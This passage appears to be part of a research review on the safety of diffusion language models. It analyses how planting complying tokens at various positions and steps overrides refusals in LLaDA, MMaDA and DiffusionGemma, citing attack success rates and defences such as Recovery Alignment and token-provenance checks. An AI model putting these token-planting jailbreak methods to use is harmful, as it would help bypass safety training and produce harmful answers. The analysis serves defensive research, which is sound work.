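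*Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) came to the opposite conclusion about position. It fixed phrases in the answers to 100 AdvBench questions and found that phrases in the middle, between the 40th and the 160th token, did more harm than phrases at the start. When the phrase was at the start, the model often began to agree but quickly went back to refusing, whereas with a phrase in the middle, it might start with a refusal and then abandon it.

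However, Xie and colleagues varied the wording along with the position, planting words of agreement at the start and words that belong inside a set of instructions in the middle. Wang and colleagues used a phrase that both agreed and implied instructions, and it was most effective at the start. The results probably conflict because a phrase that implies instructions does more damage than one that merely agrees. Wang and colleagues held the wording constant, so their result is better evidence about the effect of position. The other study is still a reason not to protect only the first few tokens.

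### How long a refusal word keeps its effect

Wang and colleagues tested whether committing a refusal word partway through generation could rescue an answer that was going wrong. They used 100 prompts that mixed plain requests with DIJA attacks. At a chosen step, they checked whether "sorry" or "can't" was the top prediction at any masked position, and if so, they committed it at the first such position. In the base models, doing this in the first few steps lowered the share of unsafe answers, but the benefit had largely gone after step 8. In the instruct models, the benefit disappeared at around steps 16 to 32.

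The intervention changes nothing if neither word is the top prediction anywhere, which presumably happens more often as the masks run out and other text accumulates. Late interventions may therefore look useless partly because they rarely take place. Wang and colleagues do not report how many answers the intervention altered at each step.

The cleanest evidence that timing matters comes from Li and colleagues, who forced "Sorry" into the first position of LLaDA's answers to disguised harmful requests, whatever the model predicted there. They inserted it at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of a 64-step run, keeping the word, its position and the number of planted tokens the same. Earlier insertions lowered the attack success rate more, and they reported an advantage of about 22.6% for inserting the word early rather than midway through the run.

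They also compared complying and refusing openings. Fixing a few complying words at the start raised LLaDA's rate of harmful answers by 76.9%, while starting with "Sorry" lowered it by 24.3%. These figures don't show which opening has the stronger effect, because they come from different kinds of requests. The complying words were tested on plain requests, which LLaDA almost always refuses, so the rate had plenty of room to rise. "Sorry" was tested on disguised requests, for which the same study elsewhere gives a normal rate of 23.95%. If the figures are percentage points, which the wording leaves open, "Sorry" prevented nearly all the harmful answers.

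Timing matters for much the same reason that the number of planted tokens does. Early steps are sensitive because the answer is still nearly empty. Li and colleagues generated 128 tokens in 64 steps, so a "Sorry" inserted at step 1 has no other tokens to compete with, while one inserted at step 32 competes with about 64.

### Why the remaining predictions follow

The network lets each position draw on the others through attention, a calculation that assigns a weight to every pair of positions. *Beyond Fully Random Masking* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, gives the formula for one attention unit as

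$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ are tables that the network computes from the current sequence, with one row of length $d_k$ per position. The weights in row $i$ of $A$ set how much information position $i$ takes from each position, including later ones. A complying phrase in the middle of an answer can therefore change the predictions for both the opening and the text after the phrase.

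A simplified calculation shows why this works against a refusal. Suppose that an answer to a request $q$ either complies ($C$) or refuses ($R$), and let $x_F$ stand for the tokens already fixed. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(C \mid q, x_F)}{P(R \mid q, x_F)} = \frac{P(C \mid q)}{P(R \mid q)} \cdot \frac{P(x_F \mid q, C)}{P(x_F \mid q, R)}.$$

Safety training makes the first factor on the right very small. The second factor compares how likely the fixed tokens are in a complying answer and in a refusal, and safety training may do little to keep it down. LLaDA's refusals are short and formulaic, so an ordinary word in the middle of the answer would be unlikely in a refusal. A few such words can make the second factor large enough to outweigh the first. The network does not calculate these factors explicitly, but it is trained to make predictions that fit the visible tokens, and a refusal no longer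 fits them well.

On this account, planting any word that refusals rarely contain can weaken a refusal, even if the word is harmless. Yamabe and Sakuma tested this by inserting single words into the middle of LLaDA's blank answer and adding up the probabilities of common refusal phrases. Words that suggest an answer already under way lowered the total most. Some words unrelated to the request also lowered it, but words for dangerous things had no consistent effect, probably because refusals often name the thing they refuse to discuss. The test used a single request, so it is suggestive at best. It still raises the possibility that tokens taken from a harmless answer might also override a refusal, but Yamabe and Sakuma give no success rates for such tokens. Comparing those rates with the dose-response table would show how much of the effect depends on planting content that complies with the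 request.

They then measured refusal across the JailbreakBench requests, using random tokens from the harmful answers. Four tokens were enough to bring the probability of the refusal phrases close to zero. Yet with four tokens in place, GPT-4o rated only 44.0% of LLaDA's finished answers harmful, and 69.3% contained a phrase from the longer refusal list. Even allowing for false matches, refusal that seems suppressed after one pass through the network apparently often returns in later steps. A few tokens fixed early therefore influence the answer strongly but do not determine it.

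As the refusal becomes less likely, the harmful answer becomes more likely. In all three models, the average probability per token of the prepared harmful answer rose above its level at the blank start once Yamabe and Sakuma put some of its tokens in place, and it kept rising as they added more.

### Does denoising protect or endanger a refusal?

*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) reports that the denoising process suppresses unsafe content step by step, and uses this "safety blessing" to explain why existing jailbreaks work less well on diffusion models. This is consistent with the experiments above. When generation starts from blanks and the sampler commits refusal words first, path dependence makes each later step more likely to continue the refusal. But the protection depends on what the sampler commits first, and the same paper presents an attack that overcomes it, including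 in Google's proprietary Gemini Diffusion.

In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a more general account, in which safety training shapes an energy landscape with a barrier between safe and harmful answers. An attacker can disguise the request so that the model does not initially lean towards a safe answer, or can intervene midway and force the generation path over the barrier. Disguising the request mainly raises the first factor in the equation above, and planting tokens raises the second.

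If the barrier is real, each request should have a threshold, where the first few planted tokens have little effect and then one more changes the answer from refusal to compliance. The rates that Yamabe and Sakuma measured rise smoothly, but this doesn't rule out thresholds, because the rates average over 100 requests, and 100 different thresholds would also produce a smooth curve. Running a single request many times, with one more planted token each time, would show whether its answers change suddenly or gradually.

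## Why safety training on complete answers leaves intermediate states uncovered

LLaDA refuses nearly every plainly harmful request, yet it usually completes a harmful answer once 16 of the 128 tokens are in place. Yamabe and Sakuma trace this to safety training that teaches the model to answer safely when generation starts from blanks. This training lowers the probability of a harmful answer from blanks, but the probability can stay high from a contaminated state, one that already contains complying tokens.

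That argument only shows what can happen. The model uses the same weights to make predictions in every state, so a change learned at the blank start may carry over to half-written answers. How much carries over depends on the training inputs, and only experiments can measure it.

### Two different probabilities

Let $q$ be a harmful request, $x^{(0)}$ the fully masked answer, $x^{(n)}$ a contaminated state after $n$ steps, and $H$ the event that the finished answer is harmful. In slightly simplified form, Yamabe and Sakuma describe standard safety training as

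$$\min_\theta\; P_\theta(H \mid q, x^{(0)})$$

and point out that

$$P_\theta(H \mid q, x^{(n)}) > P_\theta(H \mid q, x^{(0)}).$$

Pushing down the smaller number does not guarantee that the larger one falls. To see how the two are connected, let $C$ be the event that an ordinary run, in which nobody interferes, passes through a contaminated state. This can happen when the sampler commits a complying word ahead of a refusal. For a given request, the total probability of harm from blanks is then

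$$P(H) = P(C)\,P(H \mid C) + \bigl(1-P(C)\bigr)\,P(H \mid \text{not } C).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that contamination arises in 1% of runs, and that harm follows in 90% of those runs and in 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate of harm is $0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.001$, or about 1%. If further training makes contamination ten times rarer and changes nothing else, the rate falls to $0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.001$, or about 0.19%. Tests with plain requests will show a fivefold improvement. But an attacker who plants the complying tokens creates the contamination directly, and so still gets a harmful answer 90% of the time.

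The same equation shows when low harm from blanks would be reassuring. Since $P(H)$ is at least $P(C)\,P(H \mid C)$,

$$P(H \mid C) \le \frac{P(H)}{P(C)}.$$

This gives a useful ceiling only if contamination is common in ordinary runs. In the example, the ceiling is 99.9% before the extra training and above 100% after it, so it rules out almost nothing. Repairing contaminated states also helps less as those states become rarer. Eliminating all harm that follows contamination would lower the total by 0.9 percentage points before the extra training and by only 0.09 points after it.

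The example treats all contaminated states alike, but an attacker can plant token combinations that the model would almost never produce. Ordinary runs provide even less information about those states.

### What fine-tuning shows the network

Nearly all the examples used in LLaDA's supervised fine-tuning were partly filled answers. Nie and colleagues used the same random masking as in pre-training but masked only the answer, so every number of masked tokens was equally likely. A 128-token answer was completely masked in only about one in 129 training examples. Yamabe and Sakuma's description, in which the model learns to be safe only from a fully masked start, is therefore too strong for supervised fine-tuning.

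The visible tokens in fine-tuning examples all come from the correct answer. If that answer is a refusal, they are fragments of an apology, often surrounded by the end tokens that pad short answers, and the network learns to restore the rest. Fine-tuning therefore covers the blank start and states that already contain part of a refusal, but not how to continue safely from states that contain complying tokens.

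Contaminated states probably did occur in pre-training, however. The pre-training text presumably included some harmful instructions even after filtering, so the network would have learned to complete partly masked harmful passages with more harmful text. Safety training seems to have left that behavior in place.

The missing examples are also hard to produce. Safety datasets typically pair a request with complete answers, but training on intermediate states requires a safe answer that keeps the harmful tokens in place, because a standard sampler cannot remove them. Yamabe and Sakuma note that writing such answers for many contaminated states would be expensive.

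Research on accuracy has identified a broader version of the same gap. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) points out that standard training creates intermediate states by adding random noise, so the model is never trained on the states its own decoding produces. *Self-Distilled Trajectory-Aware Boltzmann Modeling* (2026) adds that random masking treats all positions alike, whereas a confidence-guided sampler fills in the easy tokens first. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) describes a model's own mistakes as plausible and related to one another, unlike the random errors used in training. A planted harmful phrase resembles those mistakes because its tokens are also consistent with one another.

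### What preference and reward training change

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, adapted it to masked diffusion. Computing the exact probability of an answer would require adding up all the orders in which the sampler could fill it in, so in place of the log-probability of answer $y$ they use an estimate $B(y)$, which measures, like the original training loss, how well the network restores $y$ after random masking. With $y_w$ as the preferred answer, $y_l$ as the rejected one, and a frozen copy of the original model as the reference, the loss for one pair is

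$$-\log \sigma\Bigl(\beta\,[B_\theta(y_w) - B_{\text{ref}}(y_w)] - \beta\,[B_\theta(y_l) - B_{\text{ref}}(y_l)]\Bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds. The loss falls when the model restores preferred answers better than the reference does and rejected answers worse.

If the rejected answer is harmful, this training does include contaminated states. The network learns to give the remaining harmful tokens a lower probability, but it is never trained on a safe continuation from those states. Probability taken from one harmful wording may go to a refusal or to another harmful wording. The loss also depends only on averages over all masking levels, so a large improvement on heavily masked answers can make up for little improvement on half-written ones.

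In reward training, the model writes its own answers, a separate reward model scores each finished answer, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. As a control for their own defence, Yamabe and Sakuma ran a version that always starts from blanks. To save computation, they replaced the probability of the whole denoising process with the probability that the network gives the finished answer in a single pass from the starting state. The updates therefore act directly on predictions from blanks, and predictions from half-written answers change only because they share the same weights. This makes the control a clean test of their argument, but it may understate what reward training could achieve if it updated the network at every step.

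### Testing the argument

Yamabe and Sakuma further trained LLaDA with each of these methods and then planted tokens from harmful answers, as in the experiment in the previous section. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, judged by GPT-4o. Brackets show the change from the original model in percentage points.

| Further training | No attack | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 8 | Step 16 | Step 32 |
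|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.3 (+6.3) | 19.0 (+1.7) | 42.7 (−1.3) | 66.7 (−2.0) | 87.7 (−1.0) | 96.3 (−0.4) |
| DPO | 4.3 (+2.3) | 10.0 (−7.3) | 26.0 (−18.0) | 51.7 (−17.0) | 81.7 (−7.0) | 95.3 (−1.4) |
| Reward training from blanks | 1.7 (−0.3) | 7.3 (−10.0) | 22.0 (−22.0) | 49.0 (−19.7) | 76.7 (−12.0) | 92.3 (−4.4) |

At step 16, all three versions still give a harmful answer in more than three quarters of cases. Recovery Alignment, Yamabe and Sakuma's proposed defence, lowers this rate to 8.3%. It differs from the reward training in the last row only by starting from contaminated states, so comparing the two gives the best evidence that it matters that these states are missing from training.

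The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look because the argument concerns training that lowers harm from blanks, and neither fine-tuning nor DPO did so on LLaDA. The original model had almost no room to improve on plain requests. Without any attack, Llama Guard 3 rated 1.0% of its answers harmful, compared with 18.0% for the DPO model. The two methods also used a different dataset from the reward training, so the rows don't show which type of training is best.

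MMaDA provides a better test because it starts out refusing hardly any requests. Reward training from blanks cut its rate of harmful answers from 79.7% to 2.0% when there was no attack, but only from 98.3% to 80.7% with 16 planted tokens. The rate on plain requests evidently doesn't determine the rate from contaminated states. The trained MMaDA and the original LLaDA both have a rate of 2.0% on plain requests, but with four planted tokens MMaDA's rate is 25.3% and LLaDA's is 44.0%.

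Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) also found this separation in *A2D*. They trained LLaDA to refuse harmful requests and tested it on HarmBench, a collection of such requests. Harmful answers to direct requests fell from 14.6% to 5.0%, but when the team fixed complying words at the start of the answer, the rate fell only from 69.6% to 65.8%. On AdvBench, the refusal-trained model's rate of harmful answers was 0% for direct requests and 82.5% after a complying start. Fine-tuning LLaDA on safe, helpful answers alone tripled the HarmBench rate for direct requests to 44.0% but lowered the rate after a complying start to 56.9%, so the two rates can move in opposite directions.

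Jeung and colleagues also looked at where safety training had changed the network's predictions. They took harmful answers written by the LLaDA base model for 150 requests, revealed them one token at a time, and compared the predictions of the safety-trained and base models at each point:

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid q, y_S)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid q, y_S)\bigr).$$

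Here $y_S$ stands for the tokens revealed so far, and the KL divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ, with zero meaning they are identical. The difference was large in the first few steps and then dropped quickly, whether tokens were revealed from left to right, by confidence or at random. Once a harmful answer was well under way, the safety-trained models predicted almost the same words as the base model. Some decline is natural, because a nearly complete text leaves little room for predictions to differ. But after Jeung and colleagues trained LLaDA 1.5 on partly masked harmful answers, its predictions stayed far from the base model's throughout, so the decline is not inevitable.

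The same problem occurs in knowledge editing. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, altered individual facts in LLaDA and Dream, such as which football club Lionel Messi plays for, by adjusting the weights until the network predicted the new answer from masks alone. This worked when the new answer was a single token. With longer answers, success dropped much more sharply than in comparable autoregressive models, because after filling in "Inter" the network has to predict "Miami" from a state that the adjustment did not cover. Including such states in the adjustment restored much of the performance. Since "Inter" is part of the desired answer, this shows that a change trained on fully masked answers can fail to carry over to partly filled ones even when the visible tokens are consistent with it.

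### Why part of the improvement carries over

Training from blanks can reduce harmful answers from contaminated states, so the strongest form of the argument, that it has no effect on them, is wrong. In the table, with four planted tokens, reward training from blanks halved LLaDA's rate of harmful answers, from 44.0% to 22.0%, and DPO lowered it to 26.0%.

Reward training cut LLaDA's odds of giving a harmful answer by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8 at every step from 1 to 32. The improvement appears to fade at later steps partly because it is measured in percentages. One simple explanation for the steady reduction is that training from blanks lowers only the odds of compliance for the request alone. In the previous section's calculation, planted tokens multiply those odds, so the odds in every contaminated state would fall by the same proportion. This is only a rough check, because the rates average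 over 100 requests that differ in difficulty.

MMaDA is an exception. Reward training lowered its odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 190 without an attack, but by a factor of only about 14 with 16 planted tokens and between 5 and 6 with 32. The effect may have shrunk partly because the new refusals were so uniform. After training, 99% of MMaDA's answers to plain requests contained a refusal phrase, and the more uniform a model's refusals are, the more strongly an ordinary word in the answer indicates that it is not a refusal.

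Sometimes only the wording of a refusal carries over. With 16 planted tokens, the share of LLaDA's answers that contained a phrase from the refusal list rose from 38.0% to 64.7% after reward training from blanks, but the share that GPT-4o rated harmful fell only from 88.7% to 76.7%. So after training, at least 41% of the answers contained a listed phrase and were still rated harmful, though some of the phrase matches are probably false positives.

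Preference optimisation is the most serious exception to the argument. Jeung and colleagues applied Zhu and colleagues' preference optimisation method to safety data, which reduced the rate of harmful answers after a complying start from 69.6% to 9.0% for LLaDA and from 64.0% to 12.7% for Dream. The rate for LLaDA 1.5, which had already been through one round of preference optimisation, fell only from 67.7% to 57.3%. Yamabe and Sakuma's results also differ greatly from Jeung and colleagues'. On JailbreakBench requests under the DIJA attack, preference optimisation lowered LLaDA's rate from 87.5% to 22.5% in one study and from 92.0% to 88.0% in the other. Differences in the training settings, the preference data or the judge could explain the gap.

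Preference optimisation could plausibly have a large effect, because it exposes the network to contaminated intermediate states whenever the rejected answer is harmful. The absence of these states from training therefore better explains the failures of fine-tuning and of reward training that starts from blanks than those of preference optimisation. Even in the more favourable study, protection was uneven. On HarmBench, DIJA still succeeded against the preference-trained models in 45.0% of cases for LLaDA, 68.1% for Dream and 72.5% for LLaDA 1.5.

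## Permanent commitment and models that can revise their tokens

Under monotonic commitment, the model cannot leave a contaminated state, because a complying word stays in the answer once committed. The same rule protects refusals, since no later prediction can replace a committed "sorry". This helps explain why Wang and colleagues could make unsafe answers rarer by committing a refusal word early.

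Letting models revise their tokens is a possible remedy, and several samplers and models from 2025 and 2026 allow it. Revision improves safety only if it removes more compliance than refusal, because a model that can delete unsafe words can also delete a refusal.

### Why a committed token never changes

Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, put the reason for this permanence into a formula. For a single position, the exact reversal of the masking process is

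$$q(z_s \mid z_t, x) = \frac{\alpha_s-\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,x + \frac{1-\alpha_s}{1-\alpha_t}\,z_t.$$

Here $x$ is the true token, $z_t$ is what the position holds now, and $z_s$ is what it holds one step later. The expected share of visible tokens rises from $\alpha_t$ to $\alpha_s$. The first fraction is the probability that the position takes the true token, and the second is the probability that it keeps its current content. A mask can therefore turn into $x$, but a position that already shows $x$ cannot change, because both terms then refer to the same token and the fractions add up to 1.

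The formula relies on every visible token being correct. This is always true in training, where the visible tokens are the unmasked part of a real text. During generation, a visible token may be a poor guess or an insertion, but the sampler keeps it anyway.

### No record of where a token came from

The standard sampler doesn't check whether a visible token should stay. At each step it finds the positions that hold the mask symbol and skips the rest. It doesn't compare the skipped positions with the tokens it committed earlier, so it would not detect a token that other software had written there.

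The network's only input is the row of tokens, so it cannot distinguish wrong tokens from correct ones, whatever their source. *Targeted Remasking*, a paper about models' own mistakes, groups the tokens around a blank by their effect on the prediction. Correct tokens push the prediction towards the right word, wrong tokens push it away, and masks push it in no particular direction.

LLaDA was also never trained to assess visible tokens, because its training loss covers only masked positions. A program could check how plausible a visible token is only by masking it and running the network again. Even this would probably miss a planted phrase of several words, because the remaining words would lead the network to predict the masked one.

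The program around the network could keep the missing record of where each token came from. LLaDA2.1's software already keeps a simple version by marking the prompt's tokens as non-editable. A sampler could also store a copy of every token it commits and compare the copy with the answer before each step. This would add very little overhead and would detect tampering by anyone who can write into the answer but can't change the program. It would not catch complying tokens that the model itself commits after a disguised request, because their origin is legitimate.

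*Re-Mask and Redirect* (Singh, 2026) reported that refusal collapsed in three safety-tuned diffusion models when an attacker could alter committed tokens, and that a model hardened with the A2D training method was even more vulnerable. Such an attacker targets refusals deliberately, whereas a sampler that revises tokens to improve the text does not. But in both cases a committed refusal can be changed, so a defence tested with permanent tokens may not work when tokens can be revised.

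### Revision works in both directions

A toy calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that a half-written answer leans either towards refusal or towards compliance. At each step, revision turns a complying answer into a refusing one with probability $a$, and a refusing answer into a complying one with probability $b$. With permanent commitment both probabilities are zero, and every answer keeps the lean it started with. Otherwise, if a share $r_0$ of the answers refuse at the start, the share after $n$ steps is

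$$r_n = \frac{a}{a+b} + \left(r_0 - \frac{a}{a+b}\right)(1-a-b)^n.$$

The table shows the share of final answers that are refusals, using invented values that favour refusal by four to one ($a = 4\%$ and $b = 1\%$).

| | Permanent commitment | Revision, 12 steps | Revision, 48 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers start out refusing | 100% | 91% | 82% |
| All answers start out complying | 0% | 37% | 73% |

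Revision corrects many contaminated answers here, but it also undoes some refusals that permanent commitment would have kept. A model that starts out refusing 98% of harmful requests would refuse about 90% after 12 steps. That would make revision a bad choice for a service whose users can only type questions, but a better one where attackers can write into the answer.

The least realistic assumption is that $a$ and $b$ stay constant. Both should shrink as the answer fills up, because the words in a nearly complete apology or set of instructions make one another more likely. Refusals and contaminated answers might then both be almost as hard to reverse as under permanent commitment.

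### Masking committed tokens again

Wang, Schiff and colleagues propose a sampler called ReMDM, which adds one setting to the standard process. This is $\sigma_t$, the probability that a visible token turns back into a mask:

$$q(z_s \mid z_t = x,\, x) = (1-\sigma_t)\,x + \sigma_t\, m,$$

where $m$ is the mask. Setting $\sigma_t$ to zero gives the standard sampler. To make up for the tokens it erases, ReMDM fills masks faster. Take a 128-token answer that is half full, with a step that should raise the visible share from 50% to 51%. The standard sampler fills each of the 64 masks with probability 2%, or 1.28 masks on average. With $\sigma_t = 0.02$, ReMDM erases 1.28 tokens on average and fills each mask with probability 4%, so it fills 2.56 and gains the same 1.28.

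The network therefore receives states with the usual amount of masking, and ReMDM works with models trained in the ordinary way. Given enough steps, it produced text almost as good as that of an autoregressive model with the same architecture. Wang, Schiff and colleagues studied the quality of text, images and molecules, and their experiments do not show how ReMDM affects refusals.

In its basic form, ReMDM erases tokens at random, so a refusal word is as likely to be erased as any other. If each token has a 2% chance of being erased at each step, a refusal word has a 36% chance of surviving 50 steps. The sampler would probably restore an erased word if the rest of the apology were still there, but early in generation the rest may not have been generated yet.

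One variant is more likely to erase tokens that the model was less confident about. It stores the probability $\psi$ that each token had when the sampler committed it, and makes the chance of erasure proportional to $e^{-\psi}$. Since $\psi$ lies between 0 and 1, the least certain token is at most 2.7 times as likely to be erased as the most certain one, so this protects a confident refusal only a little. A token inserted from outside has no stored probability, so its chance of erasure would depend on the default the programmer chose.

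Another variant writes most of a draft, repeatedly erases and rewrites part of it, and then fills the remaining gaps. The rationale is that the model will probably replace a bad token with a good one once it has plenty of context. That makes sense for grammatical errors, but if the draft complies with a harmful request, the context makes another complying word likely.

*SetCommit* (October 2026) fixes only the net number of masks to fill at each step, so its sampler can take back some earlier tokens if it fills more masks to compensate. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) mentions two other such samplers, RemeDi and CoRe. RemeDi learns which tokens to mask again. CoRe needs no extra training and looks for tokens that are brittle when their context changes.

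### A model that edits its own words

LLaDA2.1 replaces tokens directly. Bie and colleagues use two thresholds. In the notation of the first section, position $i$ takes the network's top prediction $\hat{x}^i$, with confidence $c^i$, in either of two cases:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{filling:} && x^{(n),i} \text{ is a mask and } c^i > \tau_{\text{mask}},\\
&\text{editing:} && x^{(n),i} \text{ is a different token and } c^i > \tau_{\text{edit}}.
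\end{aligned}$$

Editing also requires good predictions at visible positions, so the developers added training in which the network restores texts that have some words replaced by random ones. In the basic setting, LLaDA2.1 can edit only the block it is working on, typically 32 tokens long. An optional setting lets it return to earlier blocks.

The rule can't remove a word unless the network gives a replacement a high enough probability. *Targeted Remasking* gives the example "He felt very purple". The network assigned "purple" a probability of 0.00002, but its best alternatives, "sad" and "happy", had probabilities of 0.12 and 0.11. With an editing threshold of 0.5, neither can replace "purple", so it stays. In a response to a harmful request, a compliant word could stay for the same reason if the network divided its probability among several ways of refusing.

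In that paper, Lin Yao proposes turning suspect tokens back into masks instead. The program can select a token if its current probability is low, if that probability has dropped since the previous step, or if the network confidently predicts a different token. In most errors on CMATH, a collection of Chinese school mathematics problems, the reasoning was right but a token in the final answer was wrong. Masking suspect tokens repaired 59.4% of these cases.

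All three criteria flag tokens that don't fit the surrounding text, such as a wrong digit after correct reasoning. A fluent harmful answer has no such mismatch, and in a contaminated answer the token that doesn't fit could well be a stray "sorry". The method also limits masking to prevent endless rewriting. By default, it can mask each position only once and at most a quarter of the editable positions in one step. It might therefore mask only part of a long planted phrase, and the model might restore the missing words from the ones that remain.

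The random wrong words used to train the editor also differ from the model's own fluent mistakes. Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, trained the editor on the model's own mistakes instead, which generally improved accuracy and led to fewer edits. It also reduced a tendency to overcorrect before short factual answers.

Editing can also remove a correct token. In one example from *Targeted Remasking*, the answer should have been 857, and the model had already written the 8. While the surrounding text was still incomplete, the network gave 6 a probability of 0.64, and the editor replaced the 8. A refusal word committed early could be lost in the same way, before the model has written the rest of the apology that would support it. How often this happens is unknown. Bie and colleagues report results on 33 benchmarks, which cover knowledge,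 reasoning, coding, mathematics, tool use and following instructions, but not refusals.

### How DiffusionGemma writes a block

DiffusionGemma, Google's experimental model, uses uniform-state diffusion, in which the noise consists of random words instead of masks. In training, each token either survives or gives way to a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the probability that position $i$ holds token $v$ at noise level $t$ is

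$$P(x_t^i = v \mid x_0^i) = \kappa_t\,\delta(v, x_0^i) + \frac{1-\kappa_t}{V},$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if $v$ is the original token and 0 otherwise, $\kappa_t$ is the chance that the token survives, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, about 262,000. No symbol marks the damaged positions, so the network has to work out which words are noise.

To write an answer, the program goes through these steps:

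1. It fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens.
2. The network reads the prompt, the canvas and a summary of its own previous predictions, and computes a probability distribution for every position.
3. The sampler draws a candidate token for each position and ranks the positions by entropy, which measures how uncertain the network is about each one.
4. Starting with the most certain position, the sampler accepts candidates until their combined entropy has used up a small budget. Every other position gets a fresh random token.
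5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the network is confident and its top predictions have stopped changing, or until it reaches 48 steps. The average is about 12.
6. The program outputs the top prediction at each position, adds the finished block to the context and starts a new canvas.

The entropy of a position is $-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$, and the budget is 0.1. If the most certain positions each had an entropy of 0.01, which corresponds to a top prediction of about 99.9%, the sampler would accept 11 of them. Acceptance lasts only one step, because the sampler ranks the positions again at every step. According to Google's plain-language guide, a token loses its place when its probability falls below a threshold. The algorithm in the technical report is slightly different: a position gets a random token if the network becomes uncertain about it, but if the network becomes certain of another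 word, that word replaces the old one directly.

Tokens still become permanent at the end of each block. The technical report describes tokens in finished canvases as "permanently frozen", and they become fixed context for the rest of the answer. A typical refusal fits into a single block, so the model can revise any part of it until it is finished. A long set of harmful instructions may need several blocks, and once the first is complete, the model can stop or add a warning but can't change what it has already written in that block.

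The summary of previous predictions in step 2, called self-conditioning, gives the model a memory that LLaDA lacks. For each position, it averages the vectors for the possible words, weighted by their probabilities. A refusal word that narrowly misses being accepted can therefore still influence the next step. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) found that limiting this memory to words with a probability above 3% did not hurt performance on their capability tests, so it seems to consist mainly of a few candidate words per position.

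Self-conditioning also partly records where a word came from, because a planted word would differ from what the network had predicted at that position. But early in generation, the random words that fill most of the canvas would also differ from the network's predictions.

### Why a planted phrase doesn't look like noise

A network trained on random-word noise should be willing to doubt any word on the canvas. Whether it would doubt a planted phrase is another matter. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a visible token $v$ is genuine are

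$$\frac{P(\text{genuine} \mid v)}{P(\text{noise} \mid v)} = \frac{\kappa_t\, p(v)}{(1-\kappa_t)/V},$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of $v$ at that position given the rest of the text. Suppose that 90% of the canvas is noise and that safety training has pushed a complying word down to a probability of 1 in 10,000. The odds are then still about 3 to 1 that the word is genuine, because random noise would produce that particular word only once in 262,000 draws. If the neighbouring words raise its probability to 1%, the odds become about 290 to 1.

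This calculation describes an ideal network that relies only on what the training noise teaches it. DiffusionGemma went through further training and has a self-conditioning memory, so its real numbers will differ. The calculation still shows that learning to remove random words is different from learning to remove harmful ones, and that such a network would be very unlikely to treat a coherent phrase as noise.

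The table compares the systems described so far.

| System | What triggers a revision | What the position receives | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LLaDA | nothing | no revision | every committed token |
| ReMDM | chance, sometimes weighted by confidence | a mask | the prompt |
| LLaDA2.1 | a confident prediction of another word | that word | the prompt and, in the basic setting, finished blocks |
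| *Targeted Remasking* | a low or falling probability, or a confident prediction of another word | a mask | the prompt and finished blocks |
| DiffusionGemma | uncertainty, or a new candidate word | a random token or the new word | the prompt and finished blocks |

These triggers are either random or respond to uncertainty or a poor fit with the surrounding text. None of them measures harm, and they favour refusal only as far as the network's own predictions do. To address this, Lee and colleagues add a separate detector for unsafe content that decides when to mask tokens again.

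### How often DiffusionGemma changes its mind

When they announced the model, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag advertised "intelligent self-correction" but also described each pass as "locking in correct tokens". Measurements suggest both descriptions are partly right.

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded which positions DiffusionGemma's sampler accepted at each step. In 600 answers, they counted 4,524 cases in which the sampler stopped accepting a position it had accepted earlier. The mean was 7.5 per answer but the median was only 2, so a minority of answers accounted for most of the cases, and 220 answers had none. They call DiffusionGemma a masked model and describe these positions as returning to masks, but Google's report shows that the positions receive random tokens. Their count would also miss a word that the sampler replaced directly while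 the position stayed accepted. The prompts covered mathematics, code, facts, open-ended instructions and structured data, so the figures may not apply to harmful requests.

In one example, Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. At step 4 its top prediction was 9. Over the next three steps it worked out the reasoning further along the canvas and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. In other cases the model locked in an early wrong answer. This was common when a correction would have shifted all the following words, but it also happened when it wouldn't have. Engels and colleagues suggest that self-correction may depend on the model staying uncertain about the answer until the reasoning has settled.

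If that is right, switching between compliance and refusal should be especially hard, since it changes nearly every word and usually the length as well. DiffusionGemma settles the length very early. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted with near certainty after a single step that nothing would follow position 55, and the finished answer had 50 tokens. To switch from a page of instructions to a short refusal, the model would have to change most positions on the canvas to end tokens. Settling the length early would also make it harder to replace a short refusal with a long answer.

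In a small exploratory test on 60 harmful requests, DiffusionGemma could overwrite planted text after the first step, but this did not reliably restore refusal. The result fits the calculation above, though the test is too small to show how much protection revision gives.

### What a controlled comparison would need

A fair test of the ability to revise would use one set of weights and change only the sampler. Comparing DiffusionGemma with LLaDA would not isolate that ability, because the two also differ in size, training data, safety training and type of noise. For LLaDA2.1, setting the editing threshold to 1 switches editing off, since no prediction's probability can exceed 1. For the original LLaDA, an experimenter could run ReMDM with $\sigma_t$ at zero and then above zero. For DiffusionGemma, the experimenter could freeze each token once the sampler accepts it. Freezing tokens might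 do little harm to ordinary text, because in more than a third of the answers that Asaria and colleagues recorded, the sampler never took back an accepted position.

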